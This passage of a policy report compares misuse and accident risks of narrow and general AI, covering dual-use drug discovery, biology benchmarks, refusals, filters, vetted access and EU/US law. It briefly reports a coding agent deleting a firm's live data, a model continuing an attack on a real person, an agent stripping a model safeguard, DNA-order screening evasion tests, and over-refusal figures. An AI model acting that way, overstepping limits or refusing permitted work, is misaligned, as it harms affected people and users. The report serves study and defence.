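Narrow AI can produce results that nobody foresaw, but people know what kind of result to expect. A strong chess program may find a move that no person would have found, but it only plays chess. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, contrasts this with general-purpose AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that the subjects a general-purpose system can handle, the kinds of action it takes and the answers it gives can all be unpredictable.

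Accidents are easier to prevent in a narrow system because its maker can test it on the job it will do. A hospital can try a scan-reading program on thousands of its own patients' scans before relying on it. The maker also has fewer harmful uses to consider, since a program with one skill cannot combine it with others. And a fault in a narrow system will not spread to unrelated products, as a fault in a shared general-purpose model can.

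### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with its own task. Many discussions had assumed that the most powerful AI would be a single agent that pursued its own goals and kept improving itself. Drexler replied that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no job requires every ability at once. People could use existing services to develop new ones.

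A service with a narrow task may still need broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation. Knowing some chemistry, history and psychology would help a system translate a book well, but the system would still only take in text and return it in another language.

Drexler wanted to separate the development of AI from its use, so that customers would get a stable product that engineers had tested. He also wanted independently built systems to check one another's work. These checks would help less than he hoped if the systems made the same mistakes, as today's language models often do.

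The proposal does more to prevent accidents than misuse. Drexler intended the services, taken together, to do everything a general agent could, including coordinating one another behind a single interface. A criminal with access to all of them would have much the same abilities as one with a general-purpose agent, even if every service had passed its tests. Drexler acknowledged that the services "could empower bad actors".

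### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre would restrict generality only when it is combined with autonomy (acting with little supervision) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He thinks the most acute dangers come from systems with a high degree of all three. Under his proposal, developers of such systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness. They would face only ordinary liability if a system lacked one of the properties or if they could guarantee control over it. A self-driving car would be exempt from the stricter rule because it is narrow, and a very capable chatbot would be exempt if it could only answer questions.

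Aguirre also proposes limiting the computation used to make a model to 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4. For the limit to work, at least the United States and China would have to agree to it.

Generality, capability and autonomy are hard to separate in practice. Aguirre concedes that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a general and highly capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Developers already add autonomy when they turn a chatbot's model into an agent.

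The three properties also leave out dual use. Aguirre notes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, but his limit on computation would not cover it. By his figures, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4 and falls some five million times below the limit.

### Narrow systems in an unfamiliar world

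Tests of a narrow system are useful only if they resemble the conditions it will operate in. A scan-reading program that does well at one hospital may do badly at another with a different scanner. Uber's software only had to drive a car, but it never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Aguirre acknowledges that driving isn't really a narrow task, because a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably. A human driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows it, but a system that has learned only to avoid objects may not.

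Broader knowledge can therefore prevent accidents. Much of a narrow system's safety comes instead from what it cannot do. The scan-reading program, for example, cannot delete files or send email. A company can restrict a general-purpose model in the same way, such as by letting it only read and label customers' complaints. The model may still mislabel an unusual complaint, but it cannot cancel the customer's account.

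### A drug-discovery program that designed poisons

The strongest evidence that narrow tools can be dangerous comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose program proposed molecules for new medicines and avoided those it predicted to be toxic. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company how someone might misuse such technology. To find out, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had the program look for toxic molecules instead.

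In under six hours, the program generated about 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The team published the result in 2022 and admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us" (Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program ran on a 2015 Mac, and Urbina found the process no different from the company's ordinary work.

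The program only made predictions. Some of the molecules might be impossible to make or less toxic than predicted, and an attacker would still need materials and a skilled chemist. But the program's fixed purpose gave little protection, because the knowledge that helps a program avoid toxic molecules also helps it find them. The program also had few harmful uses to consider, yet its makers, who had spent decades using computers to improve health, missed the most obvious one.

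### Specialised biological models

Many narrow models in biology raise the same problem. Some predict how a change will affect a protein, and others design new proteins or stretches of DNA. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no sign that developers shared the riskier tools less freely.

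Narrow models can be harder to oversee than general ones because far more people can afford to build them. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build an open model as accurate as its successor, AlphaFold 3. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test such models for biological dangers before release, but developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

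Refusals are also harder to build into a specialised model. A chatbot user has to describe a request in words, which may reveal its purpose, but a protein model may receive only a string of letters representing a protein. Chan and colleagues argue that methods for making chatbots behave safely do not work well on biological models.

These models also have clear limits. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. People also needed training to use the models, so researchers used to distinguish two dangers of AI in biology. Chatbots would help novices learn what experts already knew, and specialised models would help experts design things they previously could not.

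### When a general agent runs the narrow tool

Righetti and colleagues argue that this division is breaking down. A general-purpose coding agent can install a specialised model, run it and explain the results to someone who could not have used it alone. It can also help an expert try many more designs. Teran likewise found in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) that coding agents had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers.

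In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general-purpose models on finding protein structures, generating new sequences and checking designs with specialised models. They concluded that agents could substantially lower the barriers to protein design but planned inconsistently. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. When an agent runs a narrow tool, the general-purpose model may be the only part of the system that can recognise a dangerous request, so generality can sometimes help to prevent misuse.

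In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the specialised tools add. They asked 15 general-purpose models to choose changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios, and scored the choices against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything dangerous. Zero on their scale is the average danger of the measured changes. The models averaged 0.359 alone and 0.475 with specialised tools and several rounds of revision.

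The models reached about three-quarters of their final score without any tools. The tools may not account for all of the rest, because the models also had more attempts when they used tools. Wang and colleagues ran a control with extra attempts and no tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects.

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight general-purpose models, working as agents, with trained biologists on three computer tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, disguising an order so that a DNA supplier's safety checks would miss it, and programming a laboratory robot. Between nine and 13 biologists attempted each task, without AI and with up to five hours to finish. They had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming. A perfect score was 1.

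| Task | Biologists' average | Range of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Evading safety checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The range for evading safety checks covers only four models. Three others refused every attempt, and one refused more than 90%.

The comparison probably makes the biologists look worse than they are. All three tasks involved writing code, and several biologists made programming errors. Biologists normally design pieces of DNA with dedicated software or by hand. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that evading safety checks may be the most informative task, because it depends more on biological creativity and has no published instructions.

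Liu and colleagues also tested the robot programming in a real laboratory, with an OpenAI model from 2025. A person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. Robots could therefore remove some of the manual work that held back novices in the uplift trials, although this test involved a routine procedure with a commercial kit. SecureBio cautions that the findings do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

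Agents are also limited by which specialised tools they can get. *Building Barricades* (2026), a study of AI-assisted toxin design, names the scarcity of open-source design tools as one of the main barriers to misuse, but does not expect the barriers to be insurmountable over the next decade. Agents may make these tools less scarce by helping people build or alter specialised models. In one test by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to undo part of a safeguard on an open model, though the researchers judged the resulting danger to be low.

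### Is one general model cheaper than many narrow ones?

Even if narrow systems were safer, companies might prefer one general model that can do hundreds of jobs. Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents that rewrite themselves offered "no compelling value" over a collection of services. Companies don't sell such agents today, but the industry hasn't developed as he recommended either. It built broad models first and then turned them into agents that can do many kinds of work.

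The cost of computation does not fully explain this choice. If a general model costs $400 million to train and companies build 800 products on it, the training cost is $500,000 per product. Righetti and colleagues think training AlphaFold 2 might now cost a tenth of that. Narrow models can also be cheaper to run, and Aguirre notes that companies already make smaller, specialised versions of their large models for this reason.

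Data is often a bigger obstacle. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that took scientists decades and about $12 billion to assemble. Few tasks have a comparable dataset. A shop that wants to sort customer complaints may have only a few hundred old ones to train a system on, whereas a general-purpose model can often do the job from a written description. The shop may also want the same system to look up the order and draft a reply.

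The economic objection is therefore strong for varied office work but much weaker for well-defined problems with plenty of data. Unfortunately, biology and chemistry have many such problems, so narrow models make commercial sense in some of the fields where misuse could do the most harm.

Aguirre thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI without combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He expects a limit on computation to encourage developers to train a model broadly and then specialise it, giving it expert skill in one field and reasonable competence elsewhere. He accepts that some medical advances would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

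### What generality adds to each risk

None of these studies gave narrow and general systems the same jobs and the same permissions, so we have to compare cases that differ in several ways at once.

| Case | General-purpose? | Acted without approval? | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery program | No | No | Knowledge that serves both medicine and poisoning |
| Uber's test car | No | Yes | Control of a heavy vehicle |
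| ChatGPT's invented court cases | Yes | No | Lawyers' trust in a fluent answer |
| Coding agent at PocketOS | Yes | Yes | A key that could delete live data |

Dual use has the most influence on how bad the worst misuse could be. The drug-discovery program could propose poisons even though it was narrow, and a general-purpose model that knew no chemistry would be little help to a poisoner. Generality makes more kinds of misuse possible and lets more people carry them out, because an agent can supply skills that its user lacks. Whether those people succeed also depends on their access to the AI and to the materials and equipment they need.

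Dual use matters much less for accidents than for misuse, because an ordinary ability such as deleting files can cause an accident. Generality makes failures harder to foresee because people use the system for tasks that nobody tested. The damage depends largely on the system's autonomy and access. For example, a chatbot could have suggested the deletion at PocketOS but could not have carried it out.

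Replacing general systems with narrow ones would probably prevent more accidents than misuse. A simple program for clearing out test files would not have searched for a key to PocketOS's live data. But making chatbots narrower would not reduce the risk from the drug-discovery program, which was already narrow.

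## Do safeguards against one risk make the other worse?

Companies are unlikely to give up general-purpose systems, so the risks of misuse and accidents depend heavily on the safeguards they use. The table groups the main safeguards by what they act on.

| What the safeguard acts on | Mainly against misuse | Mainly against accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the system | Access for vetted users only | Staged release, to a few users before everyone |
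| What the model writes | Refusals and partial answers | Questions about unclear instructions |
| What the system does | Monitoring, and closing abusers' accounts | Limited permissions, and confirmation before acts that nobody can undo |
| How much damage follows | Email scanners and software fixes | Backups |

Safeguards against accidents rarely make misuse easier. If an agent's access key can only change web addresses, an attacker who takes over the agent can't use the key for anything else. Backups that the agent can't reach help with recovery from sabotage as well as from mistakes. Asking users to confirm an action does little to prevent misuse, because a fraudster will just confirm it, but it doesn't make the fraud easier either.

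The main drawback of these safeguards is the time they take, and people may stop using them properly. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and only one request in a year is dangerous, its user will soon approve everything without reading. If the agent asks only before irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, the user is more likely to read each request.

Safeguards against misuse are more likely than safeguards against accidents to cause trouble for honest users, because they have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look the same.

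### Refusals and partial answers

Developers used to train models to decide whether a request was harmful, and then either answer in full or refuse. This works best when the user states a harmful purpose, but many dual-use questions state no purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks about igniting a firework display, who may be planning a celebration or building explosives.

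OpenAI introduced a different method with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI trains the model based on how safe its answers are, rather than on a guess about the user's intent. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical details, and a refusal that suggests a safer alternative. For example, if someone asks how car thieves work, it may describe well-known methods in broad terms. It should still refuse a user who clearly states that they want to do harm.

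In the last stage of training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that is just as safe might score 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can.

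Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two models that differed only in training method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the model with the new training as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's answer more helpful in 30%.

An outside test was less favourable to partial answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of questions. Each set presented the same task with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. On the ambiguous questions, an AI grader judged 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. A general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak point is.

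Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task. For example, someone who asks why a certain lock fails might get help choosing a better lock. The grader judged only 19% of such answers unsafe. These percentages are rough because the grader's ratings of harm differed most from people's on the ambiguous questions.

Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the ambiguous questions it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the right limit but had not kept to it in its original answers.

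Even a well-judged partial answer can make accidents harder to prevent. A nurse may ask at what dose a medicine becomes dangerous so that she can stay below it, but a poisoner could ask the same question in order to exceed it. If the model leaves out the dose, it may hinder the poisoner but also deprive the nurse of what she needs to prevent an accidental overdose.

### Why an accurate filter is usually wrong

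Many developers also use filters to flag dangerous requests or answers. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens with 10 million requests.

| | Number of requests | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 100 is correct. The filter wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so common that these false flags outnumber all the malicious requests. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag only about 1 harmless request in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

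How much this matters depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Blocking every flagged request would deny 10,000 people an answer, which may be justified if one of the 99 malicious requests could have led to an epidemic. Closing every flagged account would be much harder to justify.

Real cases are harder than the example because nobody can look up which requests were malicious. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity but could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm.

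### What safeguards cost biologists

A filter's mistakes affect some users more than others. Someone asking for recipes may never have a request wrongly blocked, but a virologist is more likely to, because their ordinary work uses the same words as an attacker's.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026) measured how often safeguards on assistants that answer biology questions interfere with ordinary laboratory questions. The study paired each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three added safeguards: two AI moderators and a set of rules about wording. It counted a warning, a cut or a refusal as interference. A combination passed the first test if it interfered with at most 20% of ordinary laboratory questions, allowing for statistical uncertainty. It also had to interfere more often with hazardous questions than with harmless ones on the same subjects.

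Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus. But refusals on Anthropic's side had already stopped all 47 hazardous questions, leaving none for the added safeguards to stop. The same two combinations interfered with less than 4% of ordinary laboratory questions in a further sample, but with 45% and 49% of the harmless questions close to hazardous subjects. A test on everyday questions can therefore greatly understate how much safeguards hinder people who work on dangerous diseases.

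Mahato then tried the two successful combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. Each pair had one question that a model should answer and one that it should refuse.

| Safeguard added to Opus 4.5 | Interfered with questions it should refuse | Interfered with harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about wording | 91.3% | 29.8% |
| AI moderator | 88.5% | 40.4% |

Both could tell the two kinds of question apart to a useful degree but failed to meet the 20% limit. Mahato also tested whether AI models could reliably judge what remained in an answer after someone had edited it. The models correctly identified the direction of a change only 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. No combination therefore passed all the study's tests, and the results cannot show whether the safeguards removed dangerous information.

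The study used older models, and its added safeguards were examples rather than commercial products. Experts had not independently confirmed which questions in the 104 pairs deserved a refusal. The study is therefore better evidence that calibration is difficult than that today's products have these error rates.

Researchers still complain about refusals from newer models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered it. A colleague who specialises in molecular biology rated two of the open-weight models' answers above Opus 5's.

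This was one question with one grader, but it suggests how a strict safeguard can work against its own purpose. If honest biologists switch to open-weight models that they run themselves, closed-model companies can no longer monitor their use, and refusing their requests will not have improved safety.

### Access for vetted users

Companies can reduce this drawback by finding out who the user is, which they can't tell from a question alone. Several programmes to do this began or grew in 2026.

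Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with fewer blocks, for which security professionals can apply. In return, they accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

OpenAI launched a similar programme in February and said in April that it would extend it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer refusals for users who pass additional checks. The company staged the release, starting with a limited group. In August, OpenAI extended its cyber models to firms that protect other organisations (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits vetted users from stealing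 data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a life-sciences model to selected organisations only (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In May, it launched a programme that sponsors access to this model for vetted developers of tools against pandemics (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026).

Organisations that only want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must prove their identity, show that the research fits their institution's mission, have controls against misuse by insiders, and report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

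Vetting users lowers the share of requests that are malicious. If only 1 request in 10 million from vetted users is malicious, the filter in the example would flag about 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it caught. Relaxing the filter would spare many honest users for each additional malicious request it missed. But a missed request could do more harm than usual, because vetted users get more capable models with fewer limits.

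Vetting also favours people backed by institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but offers relief only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A student or an independent scientist may have equally good reasons to request access but no way to prove them. An approved account is also valuable to a thief, who would gain its access and be treated as a vetted user.

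### Can a model know what its user is doing?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers expect too much of the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, they argued that harm usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The danger is in the document, which the model that wrote the email may never have seen. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask questions about general biology.

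Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A request for a nude image of an adult doesn't show whether that person consented, but many developers block all such requests because honest users lose little, whereas they would lose far more if models refused to write any emails.

They would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner can stop a dangerous link whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think it is easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an analyst can examine everything an account has done.

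The earlier example shows why. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 people who send 20 each, and five of these people send all the malicious ones. If an analyst investigates only accounts with at least three flags, she will almost certainly find all five. If the filter's mistakes are independent, she will on average investigate fewer than one honest person, instead of reading 10,000 harmless requests.

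In practice the filter's mistakes are not independent, since the same virologist may set it off every day. But an analyst can see that the virologist's account belongs to a university laboratory with a long record of vaccine research, which a filter checking one question would miss. The drawback is that the company must keep and read records of what people ask.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument less strongly to accidents, but engineers already assess accident risks in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that traditional safety engineering would assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. Researchers working on the safety of leading language models more often study what a model could do in any setting.

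Developers have conceded much of this. OpenAI writes that in cybersecurity "risk isn't defined by the model alone", and its vetting depends on that idea. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. Their co-authors include Kapoor and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.

But developers still train models to refuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that a blanket rule is unhelpful because some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Safe completions also partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model can judge how much an answer could help with wrongdoing without knowing who is asking.

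That answer works when the danger is in the text, such as detailed instructions for a weapon, but not for a fraudster's polite letter to a pensioner, which contains no dangerous information. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for fraud but weaker for weapons. The argument has also weakened somewhat since 2024, because an agent that handles a whole project sees much more of the context than a chatbot that writes one email. Still, a model can fail to act on the context it has. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 had been told that it was attacking a real person, and it carried on.

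### The conflict between alignment and misuse

Refusals and filters can block honest people by mistake. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that, for future AI that surpasses people at virtually every mental task, there is a more basic conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse.

A general-purpose AI system with goals its designers did not intend may try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal. Alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is meant to prevent this. But a fully aligned system would give its controllers the same power, which they might use to dominate everyone else. They could not carry out a long plan with a system that ignored their instructions, so making it obedient removes an obstacle to misuse.

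Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think current methods support this argument. Developers commonly train a model to give answers that people prefer, and researchers can also alter the patterns inside a network to make it more honest or compliant. These methods give whoever applies them fine control over a model's behaviour. A company, a government that coerces it, or anyone with the model's weights could use these methods to cause harm.

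Making a model resist misuse raises the risk of accidents, because a model that can override people with bad intentions can also override people it has misjudged. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct it or shut it down, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the wrong people could then redirect it too.

They do not think the conflict is inevitable, and they describe several ways to reduce it:

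- Developers could align a system with the interests of everyone it affects, instead of only its user or owner.
- They could aim for enough alignment to prevent a takeover without making the system a precise tool for any purpose.
- They could give it goals with clear limits, such as finishing one report, which offer less reason to seek power than open-ended goals do.
- They could make its good behaviour more stable, so that unusual or hostile requests do not change it.

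Aligning a system with everyone's interests requires somebody to decide what those interests require, and a person with access to the model's weights may be able to undo that decision. Partial alignment could leave a system obedient enough to misuse and still liable to go wrong by itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions speculative, and suggest only that current systems might face the same conflict with less at stake.

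### Where the conflict is real today

When developers make a model better at carrying out any user's wishes, they reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of misuse. A model that understood instructions perfectly would not have deleted PocketOS's data, but it would also be more useful to a fraudster. The laboratory trials suggest the same conflict, since more reliable advice would help both honest and dishonest novices.

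The conflict is much smaller when a model also considers people other than its user. If Mythos 5 had firmly refused to attack strangers, it would not have targeted the software maintainer during AISI's test, and it would have been less useful to a criminal who ordered the same attack. Such a refusal would be a small version of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's proposal to align AI with everyone it affects.

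The conflict returns when a model does more than refuse. If a model locked out users it judged malicious, or reported them to the police, and was as accurate as the filter in the example, it would act against about 100 innocent users for every malicious one. A mistaken refusal usually leaves someone without an answer, but an agent that mistakenly shut down a hospital's network to stop a suspected intruder could endanger patients. The agent would also be harder to stop if it had learned to distrust the people giving it orders.

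Refusing is a safer way to disobey than intervening, because it leaves the next decision to a person. But a refusal can still cause an accident if it comes at a bad moment. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. It should raise its objection before it starts, or at least stop at a safe point and explain what is left to do.

OpenAI tried to balance these demands in an updated version of its Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 29, 2026) arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

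Faithfulness comes first, and it means serving what people value rather than just obeying them literally, though their instructions are normally the best evidence of what they value. A coding tool that followed this guidance would not treat a request to free disk space as permission to delete customer records. OpenAI also sets firm limits that a user's wishes cannot override, to prevent misuse, and keeps the model under human oversight, to prevent it from enforcing its own judgement on people.

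This order of priorities is sensible for most uses, but it depends heavily on the model's judgement. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models must decide well when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model with that freedom can also decide badly, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real person as a character in an exercise. OpenAI also sets the limits itself, so they offer little protection against the misuse by designers that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear. Nor does a description of how a model should behave show that it behaves that way.

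### Measures that help with both risks

The measures that best avoid the conflict do not depend on knowing the user's intentions or trusting the model's judgement. Limited permissions are the clearest example, because they could have reduced the damage in both the Binance theft and the PocketOS deletion.

Monitoring what agents do also helps with both misuse and accidents. In AISI's test, a monitor that looked for connections to outside systems could have caught the attack sooner, without having to determine whether the agent was misaligned or a criminal was directing it.

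Staged release can also help with both misuse and accidents, especially if the early users include people who will look for both. A company that only tests whether strangers can misuse a model may not notice that it deletes the wrong folder.

Repairing flaws in the systems that AI can attack or damage helps against both misuse and accidents. Once a flaw is repaired, neither a criminal's AI agent nor an agent that has strayed outside its test environment can exploit it. Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects in October and acknowledged that its earlier work with partners had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

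Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider institutional measures, such as independent assessments before release and reducing the pressure on companies to race one another. They see little reason to expect these measures to reduce one risk while increasing the other.

Another advantage of permissions, backups and software repairs is that they work outside the model. A company can limit what an open-weight model may delete as easily as it can with a closed one. A bank that has fixed its software is better protected even if the attacker's model has no safeguards.

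## What do law and policy ask of makers and users?

Companies choose most of these safeguards for themselves. A government that wants to require them could copy product law, which usually starts from what a product is for. A company that sells ladders has to make them safe to climb. It should expect some customers to stand on the top step even if the instructions forbid it, but it does not have to design ladders that burglars can't use.

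Lawyers call standing on the top step of a ladder "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term covers carelessness by customers who intend no harm, so it is broader than misuse as defined at the start of this report. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) quotes it from a draft of the European Union's AI Act, along with the idea of an "intended purpose". The final Act defines that purpose by what the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

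This approach suits general-purpose models poorly. Their makers can describe the purpose only so broadly that nearly every use falls within it. They can foresee that somebody will use a chatbot for fraud, but not that a coding tool will misread a folder name at a particular company.

### How the EU regulates models as well as uses

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the duties for most systems depend on how they are used. The Act bans a few uses and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or running critical infrastructure. The maker of a high-risk system has to consider the risks from both its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.

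This works for a program that only ranks job applicants. For models that can also do many other tasks, the EU added duties that apply to the model itself, however customers use it. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Some of these models also count as having systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations. The table shows the main duties and the kind of risk each one addresses.

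| Duty | Which general-purpose models | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Mainly accidents |
| Respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | All | Neither |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | Those with systemic risk | Both |
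| Record and report serious incidents | Those with systemic risk | Both |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | Those with systemic risk | Mainly misuse |

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly risks of misuse, and the last is mainly a risk of accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

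The Act can also place a maker's duties on those who adapt an AI system or model. If an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it can take on the duties of a high-risk system's maker. Someone who alters a model can become responsible as its maker. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this normally happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than is needed to remove a model's refusals.

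The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The new date for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys is August 2028.

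The National Law Review confirms that the EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, so the legal basis of the Code of Practice is unchanged. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not fully enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained powers to investigate and punish, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The EU therefore delayed only the rules that depend on a system having a known purpose.

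The Omnibus also bans AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on December 2, 2026, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Such a ban suits "nudify" apps especially well because their purpose is obvious.

The Act does less about everyday accidents. A coding tool for a car-rental company is not on its list of high-risk uses, and a deletion that the company recovers from in two days would probably not count as a serious incident. Contracts and liability law matter more for an accident like the one at PocketOS.

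### From a binding order to voluntary guidance in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the nearest American equivalent to the EU's duties for general-purpose models. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. These requirements ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

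In June 2026, Trump signed his own order, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes as aiming to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation, and work with companies to protect government and private computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

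The 2023 order also led NIST to draft guidance for developers. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in the same month that Trump rescinded the order. It is voluntary and sets seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
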